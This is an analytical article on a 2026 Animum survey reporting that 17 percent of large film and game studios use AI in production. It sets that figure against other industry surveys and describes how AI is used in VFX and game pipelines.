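# The 2026 survey finding that 17 percent of major film and game studios use AI in production

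## What did the survey find?

A survey by Animum Creativity Advanced School, an online art school based in Málaga, Spain, found that only 17 percent of large film and game studios use artificial intelligence (AI) directly in production. By contrast, 63 percent of the professionals who took part already use AI in their own work. When asked what keeps AI out of studios, more than half named intellectual property and the law, more than half named a lack of control over the results, and one in ten named the limits of the technology.

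Every Animum figure given here comes from a short summary that Sostav, a Russian trade site for marketing and media, published on 20 August 2026, titled *Только 17% крупных кино- и игровых студий используют ИИ в производстве* ("Only 17% of large film and game studios use AI in production"). Sostav links to an article in El Publicista, a Spanish trade magazine, for the study itself, so the survey's wording has probably been translated at least once.

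The 17 is a percentage. Sostav's headline includes the percent sign, but the page's web address omits it and reads, in transliterated Russian, "only 17 large film and game studios use AI in production", which is false. The address of the El Publicista article also omits the percent sign, but its singular verb, *utiliza*, fits a percentage, while seventeen studios would need the plural *utilizan*. Anyone who first sees only the link could easily conclude that Animum had counted seventeen studios. Sostav's summary doesn't give any number of studios.

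### The school behind the survey

Animum trains people for the industry it surveyed. AD Education's *Animum*, a profile on the website of the school's parent group, describes a fully online school with more than 200 teachers and 600 students a year from Spain and Latin America. Its courses cover character design, 3D modelling, animation, visual effects and lighting. CGPress' *Animum 3D School* (2012) announced the school's online courses for Spanish speakers when it had an earlier name. Animation Career Review's *Top 10 Professional Animation Training Programs in Spain* (2026) ranks it first in Spain among non-degree programmes.

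For a survey, the school's contacts matter more than its ranking. SideFX, which makes the effects software Houdini, says in its listing *Animum 3D* that the teachers are active professionals at some of the world's most important studios. AD Education mentions staff from Pixar, Walt Disney Animation Studios and Double Negative (now DNEG), and graduates at Sony Pictures Imageworks and Ubisoft. Several of these companies also appear in the survey. Sostav does not report how Animum recruited respondents, but the school may well have found many of them through teachers and former students. That would explain how a school in Málaga reached people at firms that seldom talk about their methods.

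### What "in production" means

A studio makes a film or game through a production pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps, software and file hand-overs. *Animated Cinema and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Villén-Higueras and Expósito-Barea, 2026) lists the main steps for animation: concept, modelling, rigging, texturing, lighting, animation and compositing. For example, a concept artist draws a creature, and a modeller builds its shape in 3D. A rigger then adds a digital skeleton and controls so that it can move, and a texture artist gives it skin and colour. Animators make it act, lighters place virtual lamps around it, and compositors combine the layers into the finished picture.

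Each department passes the next one a file in an agreed format, and many people may be working from that file at once. If a creature's shape changes after the animators have begun, the rig may no longer fit and they may have to redo their shots. A new tool therefore has to make a good picture, and its output also has to open in the next department's software and remain usable through several rounds of corrections.

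Visual effects (VFX) are images made or altered by computer and combined with filmed footage. They go through much the same steps, but must also match what the camera recorded. Morales Heredia (2026) writes that film and television use them to create periods, places and characters that do not exist, more realistically than earlier techniques could.

A game shares the early steps, but its models and animations then go into a game engine, the software that redraws the picture as the player moves, and programmers write the rules that decide what happens. Cineuropa's *MIA explora cómo los motores de videojuego y la IA están remodelando* (2025) reports from an industry panel that games and animation increasingly share tools and talent, with game engines becoming a key tool for animators too. This partly justifies surveying film and game studios together, although a single figure for both hides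 any difference between them.

The 17 percent measures studio adoption, which means AI built into a studio's production pipeline with its approval. An animator asking a chatbot why a script crashed counts as individual use instead. Individual use can be common even at a studio that hasn't adopted AI.

### Clients and vendors

One company seldom makes a big-budget film alone. The client, a film studio or streaming service, pays for the work and owns it. Vendors, such as VFX houses, make parts of it under contract, and several may work on the same film. One industry voice in VFX Voice looks forward to clients seeing VFX studios as creative partners instead of vendors. People from DNEG, ILM (Industrial Light & Magic) and Framestore, the first three on the magazine's list of the largest VFX and animation companies by head count, took part in the Animum survey.

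The other companies that Sostav names have different roles in production. Netflix is mostly a client, since it commissions films and series. Sony is both a client and a supplier, because it produces films and owns the VFX house Sony Pictures Imageworks. It also makes games. EA (Electronic Arts) and Ubisoft publish games that their own studios largely develop.

This affects what an answer about "your studio" can mean, because a vendor cannot decide alone what happens to a client's footage. Advanced Television's *30% of consumers uncomfortable with GenAI in animation* (2025) summarises a report by the entertainment data company Luminate, which found that major studios, VFX houses and animation companies were running research and development on AI tools, but most restricted their use on client projects because of copyright and other legal risks. An employee of such a VFX house could truthfully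 report both that the company works on AI every day and that it does not use AI in production.

### Which AI, and where it ends up

Generative AI means models that produce text, code, images, video, sound or 3D material from instructions or examples. ChatGPT and video generators are examples. AI is a much wider category. ECIJA's *Uso de la IA en la industria del entretenimiento* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act covers systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy and produce results such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under that definition, a program that learned to remove grain from an image, or to follow an actor's outline from frame to frame, could count as AI even though it isn't what most people now picture when they hear the term.

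Sostav uses "AI" for the 17 and 63 percent figures, but describes the 15 percent as professionals whose studios completely ban "generative AI". If the questionnaire made the same distinction, a studio that uses older machine learning in its pipeline but bans generative models could count towards both the 17 and the 15 percent.

Uses of AI also differ in whether the output reaches the audience. Assistive use covers code, scripts, planning and technical chores, and leaves no AI-made material in the finished work. Final content is what people see or hear in the released film or game. In a well-known case recounted in AppleMagazine's *AI Cinema* (2025), Netflix co-chief executive Ted Sarandos confirmed that the company had used generative AI for finished visual effects in the Argentine science-fiction series *The Eternaut*. In games, the nearest equivalent is a feature that the player meets directly.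 Wccftech reports that in the 2026 Game Developers Conference survey, only 5 percent of respondents used generative AI for such features, while 19 percent used it to make assets (the models, pictures and sounds that developers use to build a game). Even some of those assets may have been placeholders that the team replaced before release.

### The design and the results

Animum based its study on a survey and interviews with 100 professionals from international companies, including ILM, DNEG, Sony, Netflix, Framestore, EA and Ubisoft. Sostav does not break down the 100 by job, country or company. It also does not report how many people were both surveyed and interviewed, or when the research took place.

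| What Animum asked about | Result, as summarised by Sostav |
| --- | --- |
| Large studios using AI directly in production (studio adoption) | 17% |
| Professionals already using AI in their work (individual use) | 63% |
| Intellectual property and law as a main barrier | 57% |
| Lack of control over results as a main barrier | 55% |
| Limits of the technology as a main barrier | 10% |
| Professionals working in studios that ban generative AI completely | 15% |
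| Use of ChatGPT | 76% |
| Use of Gemini | 61% |
| Use of Claude | 35% |
| Use of ComfyUI | Notable for image generation; no percentage |
| Professionals expecting AI to be part of big-budget film and game production by 2031 | 85% |
| Area where AI is spreading fastest | VFX |
| Area among the hardest for AI | Character animation |

The first row is the hardest to interpret because Sostav presents it as a share of studios, but Animum surveyed people. If each person answered for their own employer, then 17 percent is the share of respondents who work at a studio with AI in its pipeline, and ten colleagues at DNEG would count ten times. To get a share of studios, Animum would have had to combine the answers into one per company and settle any disagreement between colleagues, and nothing in Sostav's summary suggests that it did. The figure therefore more likely means about 17 people out of a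 hundred, with a margin of error of several points either way.

On that reading, at least 46 of the 63 users, or nearly three quarters, must work at studios that have not put AI into production. Even if every respondent at an adopting studio also uses AI personally, they account for only 17 of the 63.

Bans do not explain much of the gap. Fifteen percent of respondents work where generative AI is forbidden altogether and 17 percent where AI is in production, so at least 68 percent work in studios that have done neither. Some of these studios presumably allow AI for certain tasks or are still testing it, and others may not have decided. Similarly, 37 percent of the professionals do not yet use AI, and total bans could account for at most 15 of those 37 points. At least 22 percent of respondents therefore do not use AI even though their workplace has not banned it altogether.

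The three barriers add up to 122 percent, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one, even though Sostav writes of "the main" obstacle. At least 12 percent chose both law and control, so the groups worried about each overlap. Lack of control means the difficulty of getting a model to produce exactly what someone asked for, repeat it, and change one thing without changing the rest. An engineer might well call that a limit of the technology, so the 10 percent figure for technological limits is better evidence that few respondents think the models are too weak in general than that most find nothing technically wrong with them.

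Sostav reports that 76 percent of respondents use ChatGPT, but only 63 percent use AI in their work. Some people may use ChatGPT only at home, or the tool percentages may refer only to the 63 percent who use AI at work. In the second case, about 48 people in the sample use ChatGPT, 38 use Gemini and 22 use Claude. On both readings, the three tools rank in the same order and many people use more than one. The summary does not show that three quarters of film and game professionals use ChatGPT at work.

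All three are general-purpose assistants, which fits Sostav's account that respondents use AI most for automating technical processes and for writing code and scripts, and less for making finished images. Other research on film and television has found similar patterns. *Low use, lack of knowledge and bias towards AI* (Maroutsis, 2025) reports on a study by the Flemish Audiovisual Fund, a public funding body in Belgium, in which AI was used mainly for administrative and technical tasks. The University of Reading's *AI Skills in Film and Television Production* (2026) found that screen professionals use AI primarily for tasks not specialised to their trade, that adoption varies widely between departments, and that workers welcome the time it saves but do not want it in creative work.

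ComfyUI is the only named tool that people use to make pictures. Users connect the stages of image generation into a chain and can adjust each one. The program runs on the studio's own computers, so unreleased footage need not go to an outside company's servers. Sostav says this attracts studios because it gives them better control over the confidentiality of their projects.

Although their current practice is cautious, 85 percent of respondents expect AI to be part of the production of high-budget films and games by 2031. The forecast is about big-budget work in general, so a respondent whose studio bans AI could share it without expecting the ban to end. It also doesn't specify how much AI would count, so it could be met by anything from one approved tool for cleaning up images to a pipeline that generates whole scenes.

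## How does 17 percent fit with surveys that find AI in almost every studio?

In October 2026, two months after Sostav's article, the games consultancy Vivrato published the VAIA report, based on interviews with 101 leaders of game studios. According to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026), 94 percent of them said AI was in use in at least one stage of production, compared with the Animum survey's 17 percent. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counted. More than half of the leaders Vivrato interviewed rated AI's depth in their production pipeline at 3 or lower out of 10. Different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, and the 17 percent figure is also less precise than it looks.

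### How precise is the 17 percent?

Suppose that Animum had picked its 100 professionals at random from everyone who works at a large film or game studio, and that 17 of them said yes. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true shares that would fit such a result reasonably well. For small samples, and for shares far from one half, statisticians often prefer Wilson's version of it:

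(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample (0.17), n is the number of people (100), and z is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. The interval is centered on 18.2 percent with a half-width of 7.3 points, so it runs from about 11 to 26 percent. Sampling error could therefore produce a result of 17 percent if the true share were 25 percent, but not if it were 50 percent, let alone 94 percent.

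The real uncertainty is larger because some respondents probably worked for the same company. Ten colleagues who describe the same policy provide little more information about studios than one of them would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of respondents per company and ρ measures how alike colleagues' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). If the 100 people came from twenty companies, five from each, and colleagues always agreed, the sample would be equivalent to 20 independent answers, and the interval would widen to about 6 to 38 percent.

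Uneven numbers of respondents per company cause a different problem, which no interval captures. Suppose again that 100 respondents work at twenty companies, and 17 of them say yes. All 17 could work for one company, so that 5 percent of the studios use AI in production. Or they could be the only respondents from 17 different companies, while the other 83 work at the remaining three, so that 85 percent of the studios use it. Both cases are extreme, but in each one 17 percent of respondents say yes.

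Some respondents may also not know whether their studio uses AI. A lighting artist at a company with thousands of employees may not know what the tools team has built into the pipeline. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry gathering, runs a large survey of people who work in games. Its *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January 2026, asked whether anyone at the respondent's company or department used generative AI, and 13 percent were unsure. If 13 of Animum's 100 respondents were also unsure and answered no, then 17 of the 87 who knew said yes, or about 20 percent. If all 13 worked at studios with AI in the pipeline, the correct figure would be 30 percent.

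The sample may also lean toward artists, since a school that trains artists probably knows more of them than programmers or executives. Sostav reports that AI has gone furthest in code, scripts and technical chores, where artists could easily miss it. This would make the 17 percent lower than the true figure, although the sample must have included some people who write scripts, or scripts would hardly have been the most common use.

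It is less clear which results would suit Animum, which sells courses to people who hope to work at these studios. The low 17 percent helps the school because fewer people would pay to learn 3D modelling if studios had already handed the job to AI. The high 63 percent for individual use also helps, because it gives working artists a reason to come back for a course on AI. The school therefore had no obvious reason to shade the results in either direction. Its interests more likely shaped which questions it asked and which answers it put first.

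The ranking of the obstacles also needs care. Of the 100 respondents, 57 named legal questions and 55 named lack of control. Some named both, but a gap of two people is not statistically significant however large the overlap, so the two obstacles are effectively tied. Only 10 respondents named the limits of the technology, which is too far below the other two for chance to explain.

A few of Animum's other results can be checked against GDC's much larger survey of more than 2,300 people. Animum found that 15 percent worked at studios that banned generative AI entirely, and GDC found that 16 percent worked at companies that allowed no such tools. In Animum's survey, 76 percent used ChatGPT, compared with 74 percent of the AI users in GDC's. The figures for Gemini don't match (61 percent against 37 percent), perhaps because GDC asked earlier or because its respondents do different jobs. The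 similar results can't confirm the 17 percent, but they suggest that Animum's sample of a hundred people was not very unusual.

### The VAIA report

Vivrato's founder and chief executive is Adam Boyes, a former PlayStation executive. Between April and September 2026, the firm held 101 confidential one-to-one interviews with senior leaders and decision makers, mainly at studios headquartered in North America and Europe. Every interview used the same 44-question guide and covered nine stages of production, from concept and pre-production to live operations (running and updating a game after release) and monetisation.

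Of the 101 leaders interviewed, 98 (97 percent) had used AI in some form, and 95 (94 percent) said that AI was in use in at least one of the nine stages of production. When Vivrato asked them to rate from their own experience how deeply AI was built into their pipeline, 52 percent gave a 3 or lower out of 10. At least 46 percent of the leaders must therefore have reported AI in some stage of production and also rated its depth at 3 or lower. The answers from this group can support the claim that studios have adopted AI or the claim that they mostly haven't, depending on which question is cited.

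*Аналитики рассказали о популярности нейросетей в европейских и американских студиях* (2026), an article on the Russian games site Игромания, reports that studios most often used AI for engine and gameplay code. It was also popular for concepts and documents, and more than half of studios used it in quality control and testing.

European studios reported deeper adoption than North American ones. For art, assets and animation, VGC gives 70 percent in Europe and 53 percent in North America. If each region supplied about fifty of the interviews, chance could just about explain a gap that size, so it is only weak evidence of a real difference. Still, it makes it hard to argue that Animum's figure is low because it is a European school with European contacts.

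Vivrato's definition of AI is very broad. Boyes said that in public debate, AI in games usually means generative AI, such as chatbots, image generation and synthetic voices, while studios use AI in many other ways. His examples were machine learning that predicts "player churn" (which players are about to quit) and rules-based automation in testing. Studios had both long before ChatGPT, and rules-based automation need not involve any learning. Since live operations and monetisation are among the nine stages, a studio that used AI only to predict churn would count towards the 94 percent. Few of the artists in Animum's survey would have counted that as using AI in production.

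Counting a studio as an AI user if it says yes for any of nine stages also raises the total. If each stage independently had a 27 percent chance of involving AI, 94 percent of studios would use it in at least one. The actual shares for single stages were higher than 27 percent, with over half for testing and for art, so this effect explains only part of the 94 percent.

Like Animum, Vivrato has a commercial interest in the subject. It is a consultancy, and its finding that nearly every studio has AI but few have integrated it deeply into their work suggests strong demand for advice. Leaders who agree to answer 44 questions about AI may also be more interested in it than those who decline. On the other hand, the interviews were confidential, so leaders had no need to impress investors or reassure players, and they probably know more than a lighting artist about what happens across a whole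 studio.

### Surveys of people who make games

GDC published two editions of its survey in 2026 because it moved the report from the start of the year to the end. The second, published in November, covered more than 2,600 people in 69 countries (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*). About 63 percent of respondents live in the United States, according to GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*, and 40 percent of all respondents use generative AI tools in their work, up from 36 percent in the previous edition. Outside the United States, 44 percent use them.

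In this survey, 40 percent of respondents use AI themselves, well below Animum's 63 percent. Little of that use reaches the player. Only 8 percent use generative AI for production art or final game assets, against 73 percent for research and brainstorming. These must be shares of the AI users, since only 40 percent of respondents use AI at all. Eight percent of 40 percent is about 3 percent, so roughly one respondent in thirty uses generative AI for production art or final assets.

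The January edition is more useful on companies. In that survey, 36 percent of respondents used generative AI themselves, but 52 percent said it was in use at their company or department. Among people who didn't use it personally, 35 percent said their company did. If both questions went to the same people, non-users account for about 22 of the 52 points and users for the other 30, although users made up 36 percent of the sample. So about one in six users did not say that their company used generative AI, even though they used it for their own job. Some of these people may be freelancers or may be hiding their use. Others presumably took "used at your company" to mean official use, and people are even more likely to read Animum's phrase about using AI directly in production that way.

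Other surveys that ask game developers about their individual use of AI also disagree widely. Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games* describes a survey series in which use of generative AI rose from 24 percent in late 2024 to 36 percent, then fell to 29 percent in the latest round. The research firm SlashData surveyed more than 2,000 game developers in the third quarter of 2025 and found that 66 percent of them, and 76 percent of the professionals, used AI to help with coding or to generate creative assets.

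The results differ partly because the surveys reach different people. GDC's respondents include marketers, investors and support staff as well as developers. In its January figures, 30 percent of people at game studios used generative AI, against 58 percent at publishers, support teams and marketing firms. SlashData asked about AI in general and named coding, the task for which programmers are most likely to report using it. A survey's sponsor may also affect the results. Google Cloud, which sells AI services to studios, polled 615 developers in five markets with the Harris Poll in 2025. According to Game Industry Library's summary, 44 percent used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to optimise content. Even in that poll, 63 percent worried about intellectual property and data ownership, close to the 57 percent who cited legal obstacles in Animum's survey.

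### Japan: the same industry, counted by people and by companies

The clearest evidence of how counting people instead of companies changes the result comes from Japan, where the Computer Entertainment Supplier's Association (CESA), the industry body, surveyed both developers and companies. Haddick (2026), in *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*, reports that 85.8 percent of 1,349 developers surveyed at a Japanese developers' conference use generative AI in their work. Haddick writes that 63 percent of those users do so daily and 22.8 percent occasionally, but these figures add up to 85.8, so they are probably shares of all respondents.

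CESA's survey of its member companies gave a very different result, with 26 of 53 companies (49 percent) using generative AI in some form. Only 12, or 23 percent, used it for visual assets, and fewer still used it for story, localisation, testing or programming. Developers, however, said they use it mainly for debugging, which is part of programming. Many Japanese programmers must therefore be using AI to fix code at companies that don't list programming among their uses. As Haddick points out, the developer survey can also count many people from one company. Animum has the same problem.

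Haddick calls the 85.8 percent a significant rise from 51 percent a year earlier, but the comparison is misleading because the earlier figure counted companies. Mateo, in *CESA Report*, says that CESA surveyed the 198 companies on its members list, and Mobidictum's *51% of Japanese game companies report using AI in development* gives the number that answered as 54. The comparable figure for the later year is 49 percent of companies, and with so few companies the survey could not detect a change that small.

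### Film, animation and VFX

Evidence on film is much thinner. Nothing in it matches GDC's sample or Vivrato's 44 questions, and the most careful count is already old.

In October 2023, the Flemish Audiovisual Fund began sending questionnaires to all funding applicants, and it analysed the answers in July 2024. According to Cineuropa's *El Flanders Audiovisual Fund publica un informe*, applicants answered when they first applied, at the first payment and at the last. When they applied, 28 percent intended to use AI, while 22.2 percent of those answering at the last payment said that the project had used it. A film seldom gets from application to final payment in nine months, so these were probably mostly different projects, and the drop doesn't show that producers tried AI and gave up.

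The fund's question was broad, listing ten categories of AI, including text, audio, video and visual effects, 3D images and automated testing. Text generation was the most common. The 22 percent is the share of projects that used AI in any of these categories. The projects were publicly funded works ranging from fiction films to podcasts and games, and the survey was done when video generators were far weaker than they are now, so the figure is weak evidence about a large VFX house in 2026. The fund also found that many respondents were unsure how to answer because they didn't know what counted as AI in a finished work, which is still often unclear.

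A more recent survey by Perforce, which sells software for tracking changes to a project's files, makes it risky to assume that film simply lags behind games. According to PocketGamer.biz's *50% of game developers cite job insecurity as AI productivity grows*, respondents in media and entertainment were among the leaders in AI use, along with those in the car industry and manufacturing. Of the media and entertainment respondents, 48 percent reported productivity gains of 11 to 50 percent after adopting AI. However, Perforce's customers are technical teams, and people who use its kind of software probably work more closely with code than the average animator does.

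Surveys of the artists themselves tend to be small. Gonzáles (2026), in *Uso de la IA generativa en el sector de la animación*, collected 131 responses from the Mexican animation sector, of which 72 were complete enough to count, and warned that the sample size may limit the survey's statistical reach. Animum's sample of 100 professionals from some of the world's largest studios is respectable by comparison. Large VFX houses and streaming services rarely let outsiders survey their staff, so the Animum survey is worth taking seriously despite its flaws.

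### The surveys by what they count

The table sorts the results by what a respondent or company had to report to be counted. Percentages are of all respondents unless otherwise noted.

| What it counts | Question | Who answered | Result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any use by anyone | Has used AI in some form | 101 game-studio leaders, 2026 | 97% | VGC |
| Any use by anyone | Generative AI in use at the company or department | Over 2,300 game professionals, January 2026 edition | 52% | GDC |
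| Any use by anyone | Company uses generative AI in some form | 53 Japanese game companies, 2026 | 49% | Haddick |
| Any use by anyone | Funded project used AI | Flemish audiovisual projects at last payment, 2023–24 | 22% | Cineuropa |
| Individual use | Uses generative AI at work | 1,349 Japanese game developers, 2026 | 86% | Haddick |
| Individual use | Uses AI for code or creative assets | Over 2,000 game developers, 2025 | 66% | SlashData |
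| Individual use | Uses AI at work | 100 film and game professionals, 2026 | 63% | Sostav |
| Individual use | Uses generative AI at work | Over 2,600 game professionals, November 2026 edition | 40% | GamesRadar+ |
| Use in one stage | AI in at least one of nine stages | 101 game-studio leaders, 2026 | 94% | VGC |
| Use in one stage | AI in art, assets and animation | The same leaders, by region | 70% in Europe, 53% in North America | VGC |
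| Use in one stage | Generative AI for visual assets | 53 Japanese game companies, 2026 | 23% | Haddick |
| Deep integration | Depth in the pipeline rated 4 or higher out of 10 | 101 game-studio leaders, 2026 | 48% | VGC |
| Deep integration | AI directly in production | 100 film and game professionals, 2026 | 17% | Sostav |
| Final content | Generative AI for production art or final assets | AI users in GDC's November 2026 edition | 8% of users, about 3% of everyone | GamesRadar+ |

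Classifying the 17 percent as deep integration is a judgement, because Sostav's phrase, "directly in production processes", could also describe one approved tool in one department. If respondents read it that way, the figure belongs with use in one stage, and it conflicts much more with the VAIA report.

### How much of the gap do definitions explain?

The gap between 94 and 17 percent is 77 points. The VAIA report's figure falls 46 points, from 94 to 48 percent, when only a depth of 4 or higher counts. Both figures come from the same 101 people, so sampling, country and job title can't explain the drop. By this count, a change of definition explains about three fifths of the gap.

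The low cutoff may well explain more of the gap. A rating of 4 out of 10 is enough to count AI as part of the pipeline, and if Animum's respondents would have said yes only at about 7 or higher, the two surveys might agree closely. Nobody can say which rating corresponds to "directly in production", and two leaders who both answer 5 may mean different things.

In Japan, the figure similarly falls from 86 percent of developers to 49 percent of companies, and then to 23 percent when counting only companies that use generative AI for visual assets. With 53 companies, the 95 percent interval around that last figure runs from about 14 to 36 percent, which includes Animum's 17. The companies answered for themselves, so the figure isn't distorted by several colleagues answering for one employer.

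Individual use should also run far ahead of studio adoption because it requires less coordination. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026), a Wharton School report based on 20 interviews at game studios ranging from the smallest independents to those with the biggest budgets, found that studios began by giving individuals AI tools and automating tasks that were already easy to define. They struggled when the work became more complicated and involved several teams. A programmer can start using a chatbot in an afternoon without asking anyone, but one reluctant department or a file that won't open can delay a pipeline change for everybody.

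### What stays unexplained

Even at a depth of 4 or higher, the VAIA report's figure is 48 percent, nearly three times Animum's 17 percent. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The interval around the VAIA figure runs from about 38 to 57 percent, and the upper end of Animum's is 26 percent if its respondents were independent of each other. The intervals overlap only under the pessimistic assumption that Animum's respondents came from twenty companies and that everyone at the same company gave the same answer.

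The mix of film and games could account for much of the remaining difference, since Vivrato interviewed only game studios. If about 35 of Animum's 100 respondents worked in games and had AI in production at the VAIA report's rate of 48 percent, while the film respondents had none, the total would be 17 percent. That share is possible, since only EA and Ubisoft are purely game companies among the seven that Sostav names, and Sony does both. But this explanation requires film and VFX studios to have almost no AI in production, which fits badly with Perforce's results and with Sostav's own report that AI is spreading fastest in VFX. It fits better with Luminate's finding that most VFX houses and studios restrict AI on client projects. A breakdown of Animum's 17 people by industry would show whether the explanation is right.

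Studio size doesn't seem to explain the low figure, since large game companies don't appear to be more cautious about AI than small ones. *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026) reports that in GDC's November survey, 27 percent of developers at AAA studios, which make the most expensive games, felt encouraged or pressed to use generative AI, compared with 9 percent at independent studios. However, a studio can encourage AI use without integrating it into its games. For example, a large studio can urge its staff to use chatbots while its lawyers keep generated images out of the game.

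Leaders and staff can give different answers about AI use at the same studio. In GDC's January survey, 47 percent of upper management used generative AI tools, against 29 percent of people in lower positions, so a sample of leaders will report more personal use. A leader may also know about a trial in one team that most employees have never heard of, and so correctly report that the studio uses AI when most employees would say it doesn't. Or leaders may overestimate how widely a tool is used because they approved the budget for it, while the staff who were meant to use it have gone back to their old methods. Only a survey that asked leaders and staff at the same studios the same question could distinguish between these two explanations, and none of these surveys did.

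Finally, some people hide their use of AI. A game designer in California told GDC, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." Игромания reports that a business strategy manager at Xbox said in October 2026 that all studios had moved to AI long ago but were afraid to admit it because of players' anger. So many people attacked him for saying this that he deleted his social media profile, which is some evidence of the fear he described, but not that all studios use AI. Concealment could have lowered Animum's figures more than VAIA's, because the VAIA interviews were confidential, while Animum's respondents may have been talking to a school where they had studied or taught. But it would probably affect figures for individual use most, because an artist can hide a chatbot from the whole studio more easily than a studio can hide a step in its pipeline from the artists who work with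 the results.

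## What do film and game studios use AI for?

Studios use AI mostly for work that the audience never sees or hears, such as writing code, trying out designs and planning shots. VFX houses have also used machine learning for many years to measure and clean up footage, though people there seldom mean that by "using AI". Generated images in finished films and series are newer but spreading. Netflix told shareholders in July 2026 that it had used generative AI in about 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production (the work after filming), according to Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026).

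Netflix's figure of around 300 films doesn't contradict the Animum survey's 17 percent, because a title can count if any company working on it used generative AI for anything. Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) points out that post-production could mean editing, grading (adjusting the colours) or visual effects. If 17 percent of vendors used AI on every job, and five vendors picked at random worked on each film, then 61 percent of the films (1 − 0.83⁵) would involve AI.

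### Machine learning and generative AI in VFX

Machine-learning programs find patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Generative AI is one branch of machine learning. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study of visual effects (VFX) work by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, reports that the field has used AI and machine learning for decades to remove noise, cut out figures and erase objects. *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025), a survey of the research, lists analysing scenes, detecting objects and calibrating cameras as the earliest uses of AI in film.

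Noise removal is one way these older tools save money. To turn a 3D scene into a picture, a computer follows simulated rays of light, and if it follows too few, the picture comes out grainy. A denoiser trained on pairs of grainy and clean pictures can estimate the clean version from the grainy one, so the studio can stop the calculation much earlier and the artist sees a usable result sooner.

The French film industry's trade body FICAM calls such tools "analytic" AI. A presentation in FICAM's *Commission Innovation, Recherche et Nouvelles Technologies* (2026) explains why studios find them easier to adopt than generative AI. Analytic tools mostly recover facts about the footage, such as an actor's outline, the distance to each object or the path of the camera. A studio can test a tool on a computer-generated scene where the studio already knows these facts. When generative AI is asked for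 a stormier sky, there is no single right answer, so somebody has to judge every result. Analytic tools also fit existing pipelines because they take in one file and return another, and FICAM considers them free of intellectual property problems.

Some tools that FICAM classes as analytic also invent content. In-painting fills the hole left by an erased object, so it has to make up some of what was behind it. FICAM also classes tools that build a 3D model from a single picture as "analytic", in quotation marks, though they have to invent the back of the object. Both kinds of tool were trained on somebody's images, so FICAM goes too far when it clears all analytic AI of legal problems.

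Few people count the older tools as AI, partly because they came as new functions in software artists already used. For example, FICAM mentions rotoscoping plug-ins for Adobe's programs and DaVinci Resolve. Most of the older tools produce an outline or a measurement for another artist to work with, so clients and audiences have little to object to.

Most respondents to the Animum survey were probably thinking of generative AI. *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* (Hogg, 2026) notes that ILM used machine learning to recreate the Harrison Ford of the early 1980s in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*. An ILM employee who counted machine learning as AI would have to answer that the studio uses AI in production, and people at the other large VFX houses would probably have to say the same. So many respondents came from such companies that the total would then very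 likely have been well above 17 percent.

### From concept to release

| Step | What AI does | Main kind of AI | Does the audience see or hear the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | Suggests ideas and makes reference pictures | Generative | Seldom, because artists usually redraw or rebuild it |
| Storyboards and shot planning | Makes rough versions of planned shots | Generative | No |
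| Code and pipeline scripts | Writes, explains and corrects code | Generative | No, though a game's code ships with the game |
| Cutting out and tracking | Finds outlines and movement in footage | Machine learning | Only through the shots that depend on it |
| De-ageing and face work | Alters an actor's face | Both | Yes |
| Backgrounds and effects | Makes scenery, crowds and destruction | Generative | Yes, if it stays in the finished shot |
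| Dubbing and translation | Alters voices and translates text | Generative | Yes |
| Game testing | Plays the game to find faults | Automation and machine learning | No |
| Running a released game | Predicts which players will quit | Machine learning | No, though it affects the offers they receive |

**Concept and planning.** Andrew McNamara, who leads generative AI at the VFX company Cinesite, told Hogg about clients who want twenty versions of a design by the next day. A concept artist can use a model to produce the variations, then pick or repaint the promising ones. Usually the idea is kept, but not the image itself. One artist whom Narayan and colleagues interviewed had used generated images to find out whether people liked a concept, but traditional artists then had to rebuild everything in 3D software. A picture of a creature has no back, no skeleton and no separate layers, so later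 departments in the pipeline can't use it directly.

Storyboards (drawings of the planned shots) and pre-visualisation (rough animated versions of those shots) are made to be discarded, but using AI for them can still draw criticism. According to *AI coraz śmielej wkracza do Hollywood* (Piwoński, 2026), the director Martin Scorsese was criticised in 2026 for remarks about making storyboards with AI, even though cinema audiences would never see them.

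**Code and scripts.** A large film produces many files, and artists and engineers write small scripts to rename them, convert them or check for missing frames. A chatbot can often write such a script in a minute, and the user quickly finds out whether it works. Steve MacPherson, chief technology officer of Milk VFX, told Hogg that AI can help to analyse code and try out ideas, but that colleagues should review any code that goes into production. He was wary of "machine-generated technical debt", meaning code that works today but becomes hard to maintain. This is a greater concern for games, because AI-written gameplay code goes to every buyer and the studio may have to maintain it for years.

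**Cutting out and tracking.** To put a digital city behind an actor, a VFX artist must first separate the actor from the real background. The traditional method is rotoscoping, in which the artist draws curves around the actor and adjusts them as the actor moves. A five-second shot has 120 frames at the usual 24 frames per second. Tools such as Meta's Segment Anything can find the outline automatically. FICAM dates the third version of Segment Anything to November 2025.

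Automatic masking programs still leave work for artists, however. FICAM lists motion blur, shallow focus and figures that pass behind something as unsolved cases. Correcting an automatic mask is slow because it is made of pixels, whereas an artist can adjust a hand-drawn outline by dragging its curves. One person interviewed by Narayan and colleagues said the automatic result gets about 75 percent of the way and a skilled artist does the rest.

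Tracking software calculates how the camera moved, so that a digital object stays fixed to the ground as the view shifts. Related software can now record an actor's movements with one ordinary camera, without the special marker suit that studios traditionally needed. FICAM's example is Meshcapade, a company that grew out of research at a Max Planck Institute in Germany.

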